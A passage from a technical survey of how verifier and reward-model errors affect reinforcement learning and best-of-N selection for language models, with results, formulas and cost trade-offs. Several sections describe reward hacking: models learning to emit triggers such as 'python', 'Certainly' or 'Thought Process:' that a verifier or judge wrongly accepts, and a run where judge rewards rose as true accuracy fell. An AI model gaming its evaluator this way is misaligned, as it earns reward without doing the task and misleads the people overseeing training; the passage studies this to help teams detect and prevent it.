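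Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training could tolerate quite a lot of one kind of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 small Python problems and scored it on 90 others by the average share of unit tests passed, with a small penalty for answers in the wrong format. In the main experiment, they sometimes flipped every test result for a whole group of rollouts. The average score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0% at flip rates of up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences at 30% and below. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval for the effect runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

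Flipping all the rewards in a group is a mild form of noise for GRPO. It reverses the sign of every advantage, so with a flip rate of $p$ the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one and still has the right sign if $p$ is below one half. Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts changes which ones rank above the others. At a 10% flip rate, individual flips gave a final score of 86.3% and whole-group flips gave 88.3%, compared with 88.4% for clean rewards. Only two runs used individual flips, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

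Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a prompt came up, so a prompt that received the wrong rewards in one epoch usually received the right ones in the next. A wrong answer key gives the wrong rewards in every epoch, and the researchers note that their controlled experiments don't include such persistent mistakes.

They did, however, replace the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30B judge, the score peaked at 87.1% and ended at 86.9%. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the 4B result is what we would expect if the model had learned to earn high rewards from the judge instead of writing correct code.

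### Training on wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied persistent mistakes. Earlier work had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a dataset whose answer keys were all supposedly wrong, and the model still improved a great deal. Zhu and Kang checked the keys and excluded 16.4% of them because they were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some keys were written in an unusual format.

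The remaining 12,769 problems had keys that came from the model's own mistakes. Compared with training on clean data, training on these problems gave scores that were 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. This was no better than rewarding any answer in the right format. Using random numbers as keys did even more harm, leaving the model's scores 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training.

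On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts a particular wrong one, so $J$ is negative for that question even if its average over the dataset is high. Keys taken from the model's own mistakes are especially easy to match because the model already tends to give those answers. With these keys, the average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys.

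Real annotation errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Training on the corrected version raised the accuracy of five models by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

These papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The 1.5-point loss is similar to the losses Plesner and colleagues measured, although the tasks and models differ. Gupta and Joshi also resolve most of the dispute by separating random flips from keys that repeat the model's own errors. A team can expect a modest loss from a few random errors, but it can't rule out a large loss if it knows only the overall error rate.

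### Correcting the update

If a team knows the error rates, it can try to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces a reward $r$ of 0 or 1 with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{1 - f - g}.$$

With false-positive and false-negative rates of 10% and 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct answer then averages $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ and a wrong one averages 0, the same rewards a perfect verifier would give. But dividing by $J$ also magnifies the noise, and a small $J$ makes training unstable.

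The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $g$. It gives accepted answers a weight of $g$ and rejected answers a weight of $g - 1$, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is zero for correct answers and $-J$ for wrong ones. The model learns by moving away from wrong answers, and the average update points in the right direction without division by $J$.

GRPO's usual normalization would cancel the corrections, because it undoes any fixed rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly as advantages. This makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from correcting for the error rates and how much from dropping the normalization.

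In the main experiment with real verifier errors, a rule-based checker gave the rewards, and a small language model re-examined a random sample of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate. These are average accuracies over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
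| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points. Replacing the checker with the judge lowered the average for every model, by as much as 11.5 points.

In another experiment, the false negative rate was 5% for answers in safe formats and 45% for answers in risky ones, with a 20% false positive rate for both. Training without correction lowered the 1.5B Qwen model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. $J$ was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35), so the drop to 17.6% shows that a positive $J$ doesn't guarantee improvement when errors depend on the response.

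Neither correction can repair a wrong answer key, because both assume that the error rates are the same for every question. On a question with a wrong key, the forward correction still gives the correct answer a negative weight. When Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half the keys wrong, it did about as well as ordinary GRPO, even though they gave it the true error rates. All five modified training methods in that test finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training.

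### Errors that a model learns to trigger

The most damaging evaluator errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. In Gupta and Joshi's controlled arithmetic tasks, the verifier accepted any answer with a certain feature. When that feature was the word "python", training reduced the model's true success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, the success rate stopped rising at 64.3%. When the verifier accepted such answers only half the time, the model didn't learn to use the feature, because solving the problem earned more reward.

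The harm depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much additional reward the trigger earned. A verifier can therefore appear very accurate before training and still ruin the result. If one answer in 1,000 contains a trigger, these answers will barely raise the initial false-positive rate, but every update can make them more common.

More rollouts also make the trigger easier to find. If one answer in 1,000 contains the trigger, an update with 256 rollouts has a 23% chance of including at least one such answer, and an update with 1,024 rollouts has a 64% chance.

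Language-model judges have unintended triggers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct solution. In another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### The same verifier for training and selection

The verifier that gives rewards during training can also choose among several answers afterwards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compared the two uses on GSM8K with the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. For selection, the verifier picked one of 32 answers to each of 512 questions. For training, it provided the rewards for 80 GRPO steps, and an exact verifier then scored the model on 1,319 test questions.

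| Verifier | Accuracy with selection | Accuracy after training (two seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Exact | 77.2% | 44.4% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 42.1%, 45.9% |
| Format only | 21.3% | 26.0%, 22.5% |

With 10% of verdicts flipped, training achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from an exact verifier, but selection achieved only 57%. With 30% flipped, selection achieved 14%. A separate comparison on validation questions suggested that training achieved 61% and 83%.

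Verifier errors hurt selection because it relies on the verdict for a single answer. Suppose the model solves a question 5% of the time and the verifier misjudges 10% of both correct and incorrect answers. Only $0.045/(0.045+0.095)$, or 32%, of the answers it accepts are correct, and generating more answers doesn't raise that share. A perfect verifier would find a correct answer among 32 samples about 81% of the time. If errors were independent across repeated verdicts on the same answer, a majority vote over three verdicts would raise the correct share of accepted answers from 32% to 65%. Training averages over thousands of answers instead, and the trained model can then answer new questions without a verifier.

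Hou argues that GRPO's normalization exactly removes the main effect of random flips. This is true of the expected reward, but individual flips still give credit to the wrong rollouts. Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of about 2 points from 10% individual flips with the same kind of normalization.

The percentages in Hou's comparison also don't show that training gives better answers than selection. With the 10%-flip verifier, selection reached 53.1%, higher than either training run, but it used 32 answers per question, and selection and training used different question sets. The results come from one small model and two seeds.

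### Best-of-N with a flawed reward model

A reward model's error on each response is usually fixed, so drawing more responses increases the chance of finding one that it overrates. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the reward model adds a fixed error of similar size to each response's score. Suppose also that one response in 1,000 has a quality of −3 but always gets the highest score.

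| Responses | Chance that a bad one wins | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality if no response were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.37 | 1.66 |
| 300 | 26% | 0.73 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.05 | 2.29 |

As $N$ grows, quality rises at first and then falls below that of a single random response. If all the errors were ordinary, quality would keep rising, although more slowly than the scores. The danger of a large $N$ therefore comes mainly from rare responses with very large errors, which a test with a small $N$ may never reveal.

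In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that with an imperfect evaluator, best-of-N can work well at the right $N$ but degrades when $N$ is too large. They also propose a more cautious rule that doesn't degrade. A team without such a rule can check a sample of winners at several values of $N$ with a more reliable evaluator, and stop increasing $N$ when the winners' true quality stops improving.

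Extreme scores can also spoil training data. Some methods train a model on pairs of responses, one to prefer and one to avoid, and these are often the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of many responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way got worse as the number of responses grew. The models did better when the response to avoid was one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, instead of the lowest-scoring one.

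### A few expert labels and many cheap ones

A team can measure a judge's systematic error instead of repeating it. It scores $N$ outputs with the cheap judge and has experts label a random $n$ of them. The estimate of true quality is

$$\hat\mu = \bar s_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{all}} - \bar j_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar s_{\text{expert}}$ is the average expert label, and the other two averages are the judge's scores on all the outputs and on the labelled ones. As with PULSE's correction of predicted scores, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is badly wrong. If $V$ is the variance of expert labels and $\rho$ is their correlation with the judge's scores, the best $\lambda$ gives a variance of

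$$V\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right).$$

This fixes the reversal for policies A and B. With plenty of verdicts from the verifier, about 230 expert labels per policy give a 95% chance of choosing A. Without those verdicts, the team would need about 530 labels per policy. With only the verifier's verdicts, it would almost certainly choose B. Each policy needs its own expert labels because the verifier's errors differ between the two policies.

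If an expert label costs $c_e$ and a judged output costs $c_j$, the best ratio of the two is

$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}\cdot\frac{c_j}{c_e}}.$$

Suppose an expert label costs \$5, a judge score costs 2 cents, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best plan is to buy one expert label for every 21 judge scores. With \$1,000, the team would buy about 184 expert labels and 3,900 judge scores, which together are as precise as 470 expert labels. Spending everything on experts would buy 200 labels. If the correlation were 0.5, the best mix would be only as precise as about 250 expert labels.

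In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels by more than half. The savings they found in practice were smaller.

Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts are right equally often. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. In that case, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the expert labels is $\rho^2 = 1 - 1/(2p)$, so the team needs $1/(2p)$ times as many expert labels as it would without the judge. This fraction is 62.5% at $p = 0.8$ and approaches one half as $p$ approaches 1, so the judge can reduce the number of labels by at most half. This limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge.

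In training, occasional reliable rewards may not be enough. In the controlled experiments with triggers, using a trusted verifier on every tenth step let the model eventually overcome errors that had stopped its progress. But preventing collapse took a trusted verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. In a separate setup that used the model's own majority answer as the answer key, Gupta and Joshi report that labeling a targeted 20% of problems prevented collapse, while labeling a random 20% did not.

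### When a better evaluator is worth its price

Suppose a better evaluator costs $k$ times as much per score and reduces the systematic error from $b_1$ to $b_2$, with the same noise. A budget that buys $m$ cheap scores buys $m/k$ better ones. The better evaluator has the smaller squared error when

$$m > \frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{b_1^2 - b_2^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 12$, an evaluator that costs ten times as much and reduces the systematic error from 4 points to 1 is the better choice once the budget covers 87 scores from the cheaper evaluator. When choosing between candidates, $b$ should be the difference in their systematic errors, since an error that shifts both scores equally does not affect the comparison.

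The price of a check also matters less when the answer being checked is expensive. Suppose an attempt at a software repair costs \$2, and the team can check it for 2 cents with $J = 0.7$ or for 50 cents with $J = 0.9$. The better check costs 25 times as much but raises the total cost of an evaluation by only 24%. Comparing policies with the better check takes about 40% fewer evaluations, because $(0.7/0.9)^2 \approx 0.6$. If training time grows as $1/J$, the better check saves 22% of the training steps, which barely covers its added cost.

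A more accurate verifier doesn't always train a much better model. Gupta and Joshi review work in which one verifier was far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Consulting a small language model whenever the rule-based checker rejected an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

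A verifier's accuracy can also change as the model learns to write different answers. A team deciding whether to pay for a better verifier should therefore have experts check the current one's verdicts on the model's own outputs, before training and again after a trial run.
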